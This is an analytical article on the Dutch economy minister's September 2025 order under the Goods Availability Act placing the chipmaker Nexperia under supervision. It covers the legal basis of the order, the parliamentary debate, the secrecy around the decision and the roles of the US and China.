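# The Dutch intervention at Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, and what it shows about emergency control of technology firms

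## Nexperia, its Chinese owner and the warnings before September 2025

Nexperia is a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs, Vincent Karremans, put Nexperia under his supervision using the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that lets a minister order holders of goods to keep them available in preparation for emergencies. No Dutch government had invoked that power before, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The order, valid for at most a year, allowed Karremans to block decisions that could harm Nexperia's production or know-how. Within a week the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about the running of companies, had suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and taken away nearly all of Wingtech's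 votes. China, meanwhile, had begun to require licences for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Customers ran short of chips and some stopped production. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, but the court's measures and the harm to the company outlasted it. Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

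### What Nexperia makes, and where

Nexperia sells diodes, which let current through in one direction; transistors, which switch it on and off; and simple logic chips, which combine a few signals. These are usually, if loosely, called "legacy" chips. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament of 19 November, describes them as relatively simple chips with basic functions and little computing power, generally made with older manufacturing processes, and contrasts them with the chips in smartphones and AI systems. Nexperia ships more than 110 billion products a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025). Dividing its 2024 revenue of $2.06 billion by that number gives a little under two US cents per product.

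A two-cent part such as a diode can stop a car plant, because a control unit doesn't work without it and the manufacturer can't simply substitute another company's. Car parts have to pass the industry's own stress tests, and a new supplier needs the carmaker's approval and enough spare capacity to deliver. This dependence is short-run, though, because a carmaker can find another source given time. Nexperia is far from a monopoly. Evertiq puts its 2024 share of the markets the company defines as its own at 9.7%. *Europe's chip crisis*, a March 2026 overview by the law firm CMS, still describes a shortage but adds that car companies had found solutions.

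The shortage was possible because Nexperia splits its production between Europe and Asia. It does most of its front-end production, the making of silicon wafers, in Hamburg and Greater Manchester. It does its back-end production, which is cutting the wafers into chips, packaging them and testing them, mainly in Dongguan in southern China, Seremban in Malaysia and Cabuyao in the Philippines.

A transistor for a car's control unit starts in Hamburg as one of a great many identical transistors on a wafer. Nexperia ships the wafer to Dongguan, where the plant saws it apart, gives each transistor its contacts and casing, and tests it. Customers can mount the transistors on a circuit board only after these steps. If the wafer stays in Hamburg, the company has finished transistors that nobody can use, and the Dongguan plant has nothing to process.

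The two halves of Nexperia were unequally exposed. The head of its Chinese unit told the business news service Yicai that about 70% of shipments came out of Dongguan before the dispute (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). He had an interest in stressing his plant's importance, but how quickly customers ran short suggests that the figure was roughly right. The Malaysian and Philippine plants do the same kind of work and kept running through the autumn of 2025, so the European side still had an outlet for part of its wafers. The Chinese side had no such fallback and had to find wafers elsewhere. It announced a domestic supply chain after 330 days of disruption (DIGITIMES, *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days*, 2026).

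Karremans built his case on this arrangement. As long as Europe makes the wafers and China packages them, each side hurts itself by cutting off the other, and in his November letter he treated that mutual dependence as a safeguard for Europe's supply. If the European wafer plants had closed, only Europe would have remained dependent. He also called Nexperia the last producer of legacy chips with capacity in Europe. Taken literally, that is doubtful, because Infineon and STMicroelectronics also make older kinds of chip there, but the argument about mutual dependence holds without it.

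### From Philips to Wingtech

Nexperia began as part of Philips, the Dutch electronics group, which started making semiconductors in Nijmegen and Hamburg in the early 1950s. Philips spun off its chip division as NXP in 2006. In 2016 NXP agreed to sell the part that made cheap standard components to two Chinese investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital. JAC Capital belonged to a state-owned investment company. The sale closed in February 2017, and the business, with about 11,000 employees, took the name Nexperia.

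The new owners soon sold Nexperia to Wingtech, which until then had mainly built smartphones for other brands. Accounts of the purchase give different years because Wingtech bought in stages. In *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, a timeline sent to parliament on 2 December, Karremans (2025) dates Wingtech's majority stake to December 2019. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech acquired full ownership between 2018 and 2020 for a total of more than CNY 30 billion, about $4.5 billion.

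Zhang Xuezheng, a former STMicroelectronics engineer, founded Wingtech in 2006. He was its controlling shareholder (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026) and also chief executive of Nexperia. Wingtech owns Nexperia through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes as Nexperia's only shareholder. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* confirms that Yuching still owns the shares while a court-appointed administrator holds the voting rights.

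In most companies, the shareholders can dismiss a chief executive who acts against the company's interest. At Nexperia, Zhang was chief executive and also controlled the shareholder, through Wingtech and Yuching, so only his fellow directors, a court or a government could act against him.

The Chinese state also owned part of Wingtech. In 2021 the broadcaster CNBC traced almost 30% of the company's stock to the Chinese government, through state-run semiconductor funds and layers of holding companies that led up to the national commission for state assets. This stake explains much of the suspicion Nexperia met from Western governments. But the minister's case in September 2025 rested on Zhang's dealings with a company of his own.

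### The British, German and American measures

The British government was the first to act. In 2021 Nexperia bought the Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales. In November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the plant, citing national security and the company's ownership. Nexperia hired lawyers to challenge the decision in court, but a year later it agreed to sell Newport to the American manufacturer Vishay for $177 million. The order covered only Newport, and Nexperia went on making wafers in Greater Manchester under the same owner.

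Germany instead decided to exclude Nexperia from subsidy programmes, according to Karremans's timeline. These included the Important Projects of Common European Interest, a European scheme that lets governments fund large industrial projects that would otherwise breach state-aid rules. Hamburg is one of Nexperia's two wafer sites, so Germany was refusing to help fund a plant that its own car industry relied on.

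The Dutch government also investigated a Nexperia acquisition on security grounds. Nexperia bought Nowi, a small designer of power-management chips in Delft, in November 2022, and the government cleared the purchase a year later.

On 2 December 2024 the US Department of Commerce put Nexperia's parent company, Wingtech, on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive American-controlled goods and technology only under licence. The Federal Register's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) gives general grounds for that round of listings: the companies were working on advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, or had supported Beijing's strategy of military-civil fusion, which puts civilian technology at the service of the armed forces. Nexperia said the restrictions did not apply to it or its subsidiaries, according to SemiMedia's *Nexperia responds to Wingtech's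 addition to U.S. Entity List* (2024). That was a reasonable reading at the time, because a listing did not automatically extend to a company's subsidiaries.

The Affiliates Rule removed that protection on 29 September 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended the Entity List's restrictions to any entity at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies, even if the government had not named that entity. Stakes are added together, so two listed companies with 25% each would be enough. The rule covered Nexperia because Wingtech owned all of it. Nexperia pointed to a 60-day grace period and said it was confident of finding a solution.

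The rule was in force only briefly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused it that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the pause to 10 January 2027. The threat to Nexperia has therefore remained unresolved for more than a year. How much the rule contributed to the Dutch order, which came one day after it, is disputed.

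Nexperia lost a factory and some subsidies because of these measures, and could also lose its American suppliers. None of the measures addressed who ran the company from Nijmegen.

### The talks with the ministry

Nexperia raised that question first, when its management approached the Ministry of Economic Affairs in late 2023, shortly after the Newport sale. According to van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*, management wanted help gaining recognition as a Dutch semiconductor company. The ministry wanted to ease the security worries around the firm. These aims overlapped, and the two sides began voluntary talks.

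Accounts of the talks differ. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), the minister's letter of 14 October, describes them as constructive and brisk; Karremans spoke with Zhang in person. Van Gerven, drawing on the court's ruling as well as that letter, writes that Zhang resisted the measures that would have let Nexperia count as fully Dutch and so avoid the new American restrictions. Both accounts can be true if the European managers were willing and Zhang, their chief executive, was not. It is unclear whether the plan would have worked. The American rule is based on ownership, and Wingtech would still have owned the shares, so any exemption would presumably have needed Washington's consent.

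From July 2025 Dutch officials were also talking to the Chinese authorities, because several of the possible solutions required the Chinese government's approval. So after nearly two years, a settlement depended on Zhang and at least one foreign government, and the ministry could not compel any of them to agree. The talks had produced some commitments, and Loyens & Loeff list the failure to keep certain of them among the court's later reasons for concern. The talks had also given the ministry a working knowledge of the company and contacts inside it. On 18 September 2025 the ministry received the first reports that money and technology were leaving Nexperia for a company Zhang controlled.

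### Dates, September 2025 to December 2026

More than a year later, the dispute was still open. Wingtech had appealed the Enterprise Chamber's first rulings to the Dutch Supreme Court (Just Auto). Nexperia was claiming $2 billion in damages, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). Yet Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in the same month that the European and Chinese operations could still reunite (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026).

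| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | The ministry receives the first reports of improper transfers out of Nexperia | Karremans |
| 25 September 2025 | Karremans decides in principle to intervene | Karremans |
| 29 September 2025 | The United States issues the Affiliates Rule | Nexperia |
| 30 September 2025 | Karremans issues the order under the Act | Karremans |
| 1–2 October 2025 | Nexperia directors start an inquiry procedure; the Enterprise Chamber provisionally suspends Zhang | Karremans |
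| 4 October 2025 | China restricts exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites | Karremans |
| 7 October 2025 | After a hearing, the Enterprise Chamber keeps Zhang suspended and places nearly all votes with an administrator | Nexperia |
| 12 October 2025 | The order becomes public through third parties | Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs |
| 1 November 2025 | The United States and China announce arrangements for resuming exports of Nexperia chips | Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs |
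| 10 November 2025 | The United States suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2025 | Karremans suspends the order but keeps a duty to report transfers | Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs |
| 26 November 2025 | Wingtech appeals to the Dutch Supreme Court | Just Auto |
| 11 February 2026 | The Enterprise Chamber orders an investigation and upholds its immediate measures | Amsterdam Court of Appeal |
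| May 2026 | Wingtech sues Nexperia in Dongguan for CNY 8 billion ($1.2 billion) | Yicai Global |
| August 2026 | Wingtech announces that the Dongguan court has frozen CNY 2.1 billion in assets of Nexperia and its equipment unit | Yicai Global |
| August 2026 | Nexperia's Chinese unit presents its own wafer supply chain | DIGITIMES |
| 2 November 2026 | The Dongguan court issues a ruling that Wingtech could use to block sales of Nexperia's assets | Evertiq |
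| Early November 2026 | News breaks of Nexperia's $2 billion claim against Wingtech and three others | Li |
| 9 November 2026 | The United States extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 11 November 2026 | The Enterprise Chamber forbids Wingtech to obstruct Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million | Evertiq |
| By 1 December 2026 | Nexperia publishes its 2025 results, with $1.18 billion in one-off losses | Evertiq |

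## Choosing a law: the 1952 Act and the alternatives

After the reports of 18 September 2025, Karremans wanted to stop Zhang from moving money, technology and eventually production out of Nexperia. No Dutch law gave a minister a general power to do that. Karremans settled on the Goods Availability Act, which parliament had passed in 1952 to keep useful goods available in case of war. The ministers who proposed it had expected to amend or repeal it within a year.

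### A stopgap that stayed

The government gave its reasons in the *Memorie van Toelichting*, the explanatory memorandum it sent with the bill to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. A 1939 law already let ministers prepare for war in modest ways, such as demanding information from a company, inspecting its books or making it hold stocks. But none of this kept a factory owner from dismantling a machine the country might need. To prevent that, the state had to requisition the machine, pay for it, store it and look after it. The government wanted a cheaper, intermediate power that would let the owner keep the machine while a minister could forbid anything that might make it unavailable.

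This was supposed to be temporary. The ministers planned to revise the requisition law before 15 February 1953, and would then either amend the new Act or incorporate it into the revised law. Instead the Act stayed in force, and later governments changed it piece by piece.

The change that mattered for Nexperia came in 2004. The original text in the official gazette, the Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), concerned goods that had to remain available in case of war, danger of war or related extraordinary circumstances. By 2004 the condition in article 2 mentioned only extraordinary circumstances. The Staatsblad's *Wet van 2 december 2004* (2004) replaced that phrase with "in preparation for emergencies" and gave the Act its present short name. The government was modernising a set of emergency laws at the time, and cited changes in crisis management since the 1980s in its memorandum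 for the bill, the Tweede Kamer's *Modernisering noodwetgeving Verkeer en Waterstaat en Economische Zaken*. The Act's long title still mentions war, but a minister can now use article 2 without a war or the threat of one.

### What a minister can order

Any minister may use the Act with the consent of the Minister of Economic Affairs. Karremans held that post himself, so he needed nobody else's signature. Under article 2 he could order the holder of a good:

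- not to change the good, its condition, its location or its use without written permission;
- to make particular changes to it;
- not to consume or process it without permission;
- to maintain it properly.

A holder can be an owner, a user or anyone else who has the good. Article 2a, which Parliament added through the Staatsblad's *Wet van 5 juli 1962* (1962), lets a minister take temporary charge of a good to examine its condition or suitability.

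Article 7 lets ministers appoint supervisors. The 1952 text allowed them to inspect any document they needed and enter premises, with police help if necessary. The government of the day preferred regular checks to criminal investigations because the goods might already be gone by the time of an investigation. On the day of the order, Karremans appointed his ministry's economic security supervision staff as supervisors through the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025). The government gazette printed that decree on 1 October, eleven days before the order became public.

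The Act suited a minister who wanted to move quickly and quietly. Under the 1952 text, the minister can deliver an order to a single holder without publishing it. The state also acquires nothing, so although it owes compensation for damage that an order causes, it doesn't have to buy the goods or run the business.

### Whether factories, patents and know-how are goods

The argument for applying the Act to Nexperia is that the company's production equipment, know-how and intellectual property are goods, and that Zhang was about to move them out of Europe's reach. Without them, Europe would depend on other countries for essential chips and would be badly exposed if deliveries stopped in a future crisis, so on this argument keeping them counts as preparing for an emergency. The minister judged that an order was necessary to keep them.

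In 1952 the Act defined goods as all things, movable or immovable, tangible or intangible. The government included intangibles to give the law the widest possible reach. Today the Act uses the Civil Code's definition of goods, which covers all things (physical objects that people can control) and all property rights. A furnace in a wafer plant is a thing and a patent is a property right, so both are goods.

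Know-how is harder to classify. An unpatented process recipe known to Nexperia's engineers is not an object or, on the usual view, a property right. The paper or disk that holds it is an object, but someone can copy the contents without moving the original. Karremans nevertheless counted know-how among the means of production he wanted to protect.

Critics also objected that the Act was the wrong kind of law. *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia* is the transcript of a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, on 4 December 2025. In it, Van der Lee of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA argued that the Act concerns the availability of goods, whereas it was a company that was in danger. The Act's text partly supports him, since it contains nothing about directors, budgets or board decisions. Yet Karremans told the house that the Act obliges a company to keep operating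 and to ask his permission for important strategic decisions.

A minister with power over goods can control a company's decision only by treating it as a change to some good, which is often possible. Closing a wafer line changes how the machines are used, and shipping them to China changes where they are, so a minister can require permission for both.

The Act works less well for patents. Article 2 does not expressly ban selling a good, but an order also binds the next holder, and the seller must tell the buyer about it. While this makes sense for a lathe that passes between Dutch factories, it is close to useless if patents pass to a foreign company that the minister cannot compel to obey the order. To block such a transfer, Karremans would have to argue that it changes a patent's condition or use.

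A duty to keep producing is also hard to reconcile with the Act. Karremans said his order allowed and even required production to continue, but in 1952 the government had explained that article 2 could not be used to order anyone to consume or process goods. The best answer is probably that he forbade Nexperia to change how it used its machines, which has much the same effect as ordering it to keep producing.

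The wafer plants at the centre of the argument were in Germany and Britain. The Act lets a minister demand compliance abroad. The 1952 government gave the example of a cargo at sea or in a foreign port, with the local government cooperating where necessary. Karremans relied on the company's structure. In *De situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (2025), his written exchange with Oualhadj, a member for the liberal party D66, he explained that the order works through the headquarters, which controls the subsidiaries at home and abroad. This makes legal sense as long as the subsidiaries obey the headquarters.

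### Whether anything was about to run out

Van der Lee accepted that Nexperia as a company was in danger, but he doubted that anyone was about to run out of chips, since many competitors make similar ones. Dekker, of the far-right Forum for Democracy, likewise described the Act as a tool for imminent shortages.

Karremans and his critics had different goods in mind. The critics meant chips, which were not in short supply in September 2025, while Karremans meant the plants, patents and know-how behind them. If these left Europe, the mutual dependence he valued would become one-sided. He could therefore speak of an acute threat even though the shortage itself was years away or might never come. When he explained this in the debate, Van der Lee replied that he understood the reasoning and even agreed with it, but he still didn't think the 1952 law was meant for such a case.

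The Act's history supports Karremans's position here. The government of 1952 wanted to secure goods before anyone needed them, because requisitioning everything in advance was too expensive and waiting was too risky. If a minister could act only once a shortage was imminent, the Act would not serve its original purpose. But it is fair to complain that Karremans overstated the stakes when he told parliament that Europe would have lost all its remaining capacity for this type of chip without his intervention.

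Karremans also had to show that the goods really were being moved out. He told the House that he had seen the evidence himself and that it was overwhelming, but he wouldn't describe it in public, to protect national security and his sources. He pointed out that the Enterprise Chamber had reached the same conclusion almost at once. The court's agreement is good support for the claim that Zhang was harming the company, but weaker support for the claim about chip supply, which the court was not asked to judge.

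### An emergency that nobody had named

Three MPs for the centrist party New Social Contract quoted article 2 to the minister and asked which emergency he had relied on (Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025, *De ingreep bij Nexperia en berichtgeving Bloomberg*).

Karremans didn't name one. He answered that a serious threat to Dutch economic security can count as an emergency. The law, he wrote, doesn't require a specific emergency to be in prospect, only an imaginable one. For Nexperia he gave this reasoning:

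1. The company makes a large number of widely used chips, and the Dutch and European economies depend on its capacity to produce and develop them.
2. If that capacity disappears from Europe, Europe will depend completely on other countries for these chips.
3. When supply from other countries breaks down, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, Dutch and European society suffers considerable damage, and so does economic security.

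This reading of the words "in preparation for emergencies" is hard to fault, since a government that stores grain doesn't have to predict whether a flood or a war will empty the shops. But anyone can imagine an emergency involving seeds, medicines, transformers or almost anything else a modern economy needs. If imagining one is enough, the word "emergencies" excludes very little, and the real limit on the power is the requirement that an order be necessary.

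The Act also leaves that to the minister, since an order must be necessary "in his judgment". A Dutch court can review that judgment, but nobody knew how strictly it would because, as Van der Lee noted, there was no case law on the Act.

Oualhadj asked the minister, Karremans, which objective criteria he had used to decide that the conditions of article 2 were met. He replied by describing the evidence against Zhang. She also asked how the Act's use would stay predictable for foreign investors. He answered that it was an exceptional instrument for very exceptional circumstances, and that the government would use it only where other legal means fell short. This is a policy promise that a later minister could drop. It also makes the case for the order depend on what other legal means the government had.

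### The Vifo Act

Karremans said that his ministry had examined several measures and that the Act was the only suitable and proportionate one. He wanted to protect the means of production from Zhang while disturbing the business as little as possible. He refused a request to publish the legal advice, saying that the file was classified and contained confidential business information. Outsiders can therefore check his conclusion only against the laws themselves.

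The Dutch government had already tried negotiating with Nexperia. They had discussed an independent supervisory board, a security and integrity policy, and the sale of a substantial minority stake to end Wingtech's complete control.

The Vifo Act, in force since June 2023, is the obvious law for dealing with a risky foreign owner. It applies to companies that provide vital services, manage certain high-tech business campuses or work with sensitive technology. Anyone who wants to take control of such a company has to notify the Ministry of Economic Affairs and wait for clearance before completing the deal. For the most sensitive technologies, acquiring a tenth of the votes is enough to require notification. The minister can approve the investment, attach conditions or prohibit it.

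The Vifo Act applies retroactively to deals completed after 8 September 2020, so the government could examine Nexperia's purchase of Nowi. It did not cover Wingtech's acquisition of a majority in Nexperia, which took place in December 2019, nine months before that date. Karremans told parliament that there had been no legal means to prevent that sale. As he remembered it, public consultation on the draft law began only in 2020.

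An earlier cut-off date would not have solved the problem of September 2025 either, because the Vifo Act screens buyers and nobody was buying Nexperia that month. Its existing owner was supporting a chief executive who moved assets elsewhere. A screening law can do little about that unless the government attached suitable conditions when the owner acquired the company.

Van Lanschot, a Christian Democrat, considered a sale like Nexperia's unthinkable today. That may be true, but Grinwis of the Christian Union recalled that in 2017 the ministry had seen no vital security interests at stake, so it might well have cleared the sale even with a screening law in place.

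### Nationalisation and emergency law

When members asked about other options, Karremans replied that one soon arrives at nationalisation or state emergency law.

Nationalisation would have dealt with the cause of the trouble, because Zhang's position depended on Wingtech's shares. But the state would have had to pay for those shares, presumably billions. The Netherlands nationalised the bank SNS Reaal in 2013 under rules for financial institutions, and the former owners fought over compensation for years. No such rules exist for chipmakers, so parliament would presumably have had to pass a special law, in public, while Zhang was still in charge.

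The state could also have taken the equipment and left the shares alone. *Bevoegdhedenschema schaarste algemeen* (Ten Dam, Daniels and Brainich, 2025), a handbook of government powers during scarcity, lists requisition and expropriation among the measures open to central government. The ministers of 1952 complained that requisition leaves the state with goods it has to look after. For a ministry, running a wafer plant is much harder than storing a truck.

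Karremans could fairly claim that his choice was milder, because the Act affected neither Wingtech's shareholding nor Zhang's position as chief executive. Leaving Zhang in his job was also the Act's main weakness, since Karremans considered him the threat.

The strongest articles in Dutch emergency statutes have no effect until the government activates them. As amended in 2004, the Distribution Act lets a minister order a company to make and deliver a fixed quantity of designated goods. The government must first activate this power by royal decree on the prime minister's proposal, and may do so only if extraordinary circumstances make it necessary. It must publish the decree and immediately send the lower house a bill on keeping the power in force. If parliament rejects the bill, the government must deactivate the power.

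The government can go further and declare a state of emergency, which applies to the whole country. As the constitutional lawyer Voermans explains, even a limited state of emergency lets the government activate parts of the Wartime Act and the Requisition Act. The government can then also use a law that allows curfews and internment.

These powers would have been far too drastic for Nexperia and poorly suited to the problem. In September 2025 there was no shortage to justify a production order, and one would not have kept any patents in the company. A published decree would also have warned Zhang.

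The comparison is still uncomfortable for Karremans. Before a minister can use the Distribution Act to make a factory deliver chips, the cabinet has to issue a public decree and parliament gets a vote. Under the Goods Availability Act, Karremans could use a letter that parliament didn't see to make a multinational's strategic decisions subject to his permission. The lawmakers of 1952 presumably didn't require a vote because they had in mind orders to keep a machine in place and in good repair.

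### Leaving it to the courts

Nanninga, of the right-wing party JA21, doubted that an order could stop knowledge from leaking and asked why existing laws against industrial espionage and theft weren't enough. Karremans answered that Zhang needed other people's cooperation. The order bound every director, with penalties for breaking it, so Zhang could no longer act alone. This answer is reasonable for patents and machines, whose transfer leaves records, but less convincing for a file that an engineer can email. Criminal law would hardly have worked better, because it mostly applies after the event, and a transfer that a chief executive approves with the owner's support doesn't look much like theft.

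Van der Lee preferred company law. The inquiry procedure that Nexperia's directors started just after the order led to measures that went much further than anything Karremans could do under the Act. Van der Lee thought the minister should have let the court rule first and kept the Act in reserve in case the ruling was too weak. He also thought a judge's decision would have been harder for China to dismiss as politics. Vermeer, of the farmers' party BBB, found this naive and argued that China wouldn't care which Dutch institution had acted.

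Karremans replied that he had no assurance that the directors would go to court, and that under the rule of law he couldn't push them to. If they did, he couldn't know when or how the court would rule, and they could withdraw the case at any time. He also stressed that the Enterprise Chamber protects the interest of the company, which can differ from the public interest. A chipmaker might benefit from closing an expensive plant in Hamburg, for instance, while Europe would still want the plant.

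Van der Lee found it hard to believe that the ministry hadn't expected the lawsuit. The ministry had been in close contact with the company, and directors risk personal liability if they stand by while their company is in danger. But even if the ministry did expect a lawsuit, it couldn't rely on one. As it turned out, waiting for the lawsuit would have delayed action by a day or two, but Karremans couldn't know that on 30 September, and a patent transfer in the meantime might have been impossible to undo.

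Karremans therefore had fairly good reasons for issuing the order, but they were weaker reasons for keeping it. From 7 October, a ruling made after a full hearing kept Zhang out of office, and Wingtech could no longer use its votes to bring him back. Grinwis asked why the minister hadn't suspended the order then. Karremans answered that he would not rely on two directors who could still drop their case to protect the public interest, and that China's export restriction had put him in a very different situation. He kept the order in force for another six weeks.

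## Twelve days from first warning to order

The first reports about Zhang reached the Ministry of Economic Affairs on 18 September 2025, and the minister, Karremans, signed the order on 30 September. He sent parliament a timeline on 2 December because Dassen, of the pro-European party Volt, had asked what the government knew when it made each choice. The timeline covers the twelve days before the order in less than a page. Karremans's answers to written questions and the debate of 4 December fill some of the gaps.

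### What the ministry learned

The first reports concerned changes to Nexperia's daily operations and strategy. Money, technology and knowledge had gone, with Wingtech's support, to a foreign company outside the Nexperia group that Zhang controlled and largely owned. There were also well-advanced plans to close or drastically shrink the European factories and research sites once enough had been transferred. More evidence came in over the following days, and on 25 September Karremans decided in principle to intervene.

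The minister has described that week only in general terms. He told the Tweede Kamer that a minister gets signals, investigates them and gathers information until the picture is complete, and doesn't use a law like this because of a few rumours. He was more specific about Zhang in his written answers of 19 November (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). He accused Zhang of enriching himself by moving knowledge and capacity to a factory he owned personally, endangering the group's finances, and trying to dismiss employees and fellow directors improperly.

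Court documents support much of this. According to DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), Zhang had Nexperia order $200 million worth of wafers from another of his companies, about three times what Nexperia needed, and replaced several Dutch managers with inexperienced people. The judges saw conflicts of interest and conduct that "bordered on recklessness". In the debate, Van Lanschot added that a finance director had lost access to the company's bank accounts and that a transfer of patents was planned.

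The wafer purchase is strong evidence that Zhang was using Nexperia's money to help his own business, but weaker evidence that he meant to close Hamburg. The closure plan matters most for an order under the Goods Availability Act, and the public still has mostly the minister's word for it.

Accounts also differ on where the assets were going. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, writes that Zhang planned to move them to Wingtech in China, while Karremans describes a company outside the group that Zhang largely owned. The difference matters because a parent company often moves assets between its subsidiaries, which can be legitimate, but a chief executive who moves them to his private company is also taking them from the parent's other shareholders.

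Karremans has kept the underlying evidence secret. On 27 November officials gave some MPs a confidential briefing, but the chair of the December debate reminded members that they couldn't use anything from it. Van der Lee had skipped the briefing so that he could speak freely.

Karremans has not identified his sources. When Dassen asked whether he had spoken to Nexperia's directors about going to court, Karremans refused to answer in public, partly to protect the directors' interests. His refusal is consistent with some directors having informed the ministry, but it doesn't prove that they did.

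### Who took part in the decision

Before issuing the order, Karremans contacted the prime minister, the deputy prime ministers, the ministers of foreign affairs and defence, and the state secretary for foreign trade and development. Verouden and colleagues asked him which departments had contributed to the risk analysis, naming finance, justice and the interior among others. He replied by listing the people he had contacted. They also asked whether the full cabinet had discussed or approved the order. He said that cabinet proceedings were secret, but that the matter had come up regularly in cabinet.

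It is therefore unclear whether his colleagues approved the decision or only heard about it. The Act didn't require their approval, but having it would have helped him politically. The cabinet had already resigned and was governing as a caretaker during an election campaign. The three MPs asked why he hadn't brought in the leaders of the main parties, and whether he had discussed the plan with the campaign team of his own party, the right-wing liberal VVD. He said he had left out the party leaders to limit how many people knew, and had not discussed the plan with the campaign team. His efforts to keep the order out of the news are hard to reconcile with some people's accusation that it was a campaign stunt.

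### Who heard about the order, and when

Karremans defended the secrecy by arguing that every additional person who knew made it more likely that Zhang would find out, and Zhang could have hurried the transfers through before the order arrived. A leak might also have exposed the ministry's sources. Karremans considered telling other European governments in advance but decided against it. He said he trusted them, but a minister who hears such news consults officials, the officials have questions, and soon many people in several countries know. Coordination would also have taken time.

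| Who | When they heard | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Selected members of the cabinet | Before the order | Consultation by the minister |
| Nexperia | 30 September | The ministry delivered the order |
| Germany and the United Kingdom | 30 September | Nexperia has important factories there, and the ministry wanted help in supervising compliance |
| United States | 30 September, just after the order | The Affiliates Rule would affect Nexperia |
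| China | 30 September, just after the order | A Dutch policy of "no surprises" |
| European Commission | "Soon after" Germany and the UK; no published date | The order would affect European industry |
| The public | 12 October | Third parties revealed the order |
| Dutch parliament | 14 October | A letter from the minister |

The argument is convincing for the days up to 30 September, because some transfers would have been nearly impossible to reverse and the person running the company had to be kept unaware.

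By the evening of 30 September Nexperia had the order and the Dutch government had told Beijing about it, so there was little left to hide from Zhang. Secrecy therefore doesn't explain why the Dutch parliament heard two weeks after the Chinese government and two days after newspapers reported it.

Karremans gave other reasons for this period. He told the Tweede Kamer that his ministry never comments on individual companies and that he had no obligation to inform parliament. He had wanted to keep the affair "under the radar" in the interest of the company and the Dutch economy. In his first letter, he also noted that the proceedings before the Enterprise Chamber were confidential until 13 October. That may explain why he couldn't say more about the court case, but not why he kept quiet about the order, which he had issued himself.

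These reasons are weaker, particularly after 4 October, when China restricted exports and the affair no longer concerned only one company. The confidential briefing of 27 November shows that he could have told at least some MPs without telling the public. When the three MPs asked whether the constitution obliged him to inform parliament promptly and on his own initiative, he referred them to the letters he had already sent.

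Other countries had a similar complaint. Dassen implied that the minister could have phoned his European colleagues. Martens-America, of the VVD, compared this to asking the neighbourhood chat group, while your house is burning, whether the fire engine may come. Dassen replied that the whole of European industry had then caught fire, and that other countries would have liked to know beforehand.

As a compromise, Nanninga suggested that the minister could have warned other governments without revealing the whole plan. Such a warning would probably have prompted the questions Karremans wanted to avoid. Van der Lee made a better suggestion, that European governments set up procedures for sharing economic security secrets like those they already have for military ones. Karremans agreed that governments should discuss this when no case is pending and they have enough time.

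He also said that the allies knew "far" before the order became public. They had at most twelve days' notice. The Commission had less, because he informed it once he knew that European industry would be affected. That suggests around 4 October, though he has never given a date.

Nexperia's customers had no official warning. Karremans left it to the company to talk to them, so carmakers had no chance to build up stocks. This was hard to avoid before 30 September, because a warning to that many buyers would hardly have stayed secret for a day.

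In November Karremans told the *Guardian* that he "would do it all again". He was more careful in the December debate. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (2025) reports that he admitted he "could certainly have handled things differently". His examples were a quotation in the press and remarks in talks with foreign colleagues. When Oualhadj asked whether, knowing what he knew now, he would again leave out the European partners, he found it difficult to say.

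### Whether Washington was behind it

The order came one day after the Affiliates Rule, and many people in China and some in The Hague doubted that this was a coincidence.

In March 2025 the research firm Rhodium Group wrote that Washington wanted to push The Hague "to finish the job" on Nexperia by making Chinese ownership of the company untenable. Van Gerven (2025), in *Nexperia-gate*, argues that the court documents proved Rhodium right. They show that American officials warned the Dutch about Nexperia in June. Dassen summarised the warning as being that Zhang had no future at the company. After reading the court's findings, he found it almost unimaginable that the Americans had not been actively involved.

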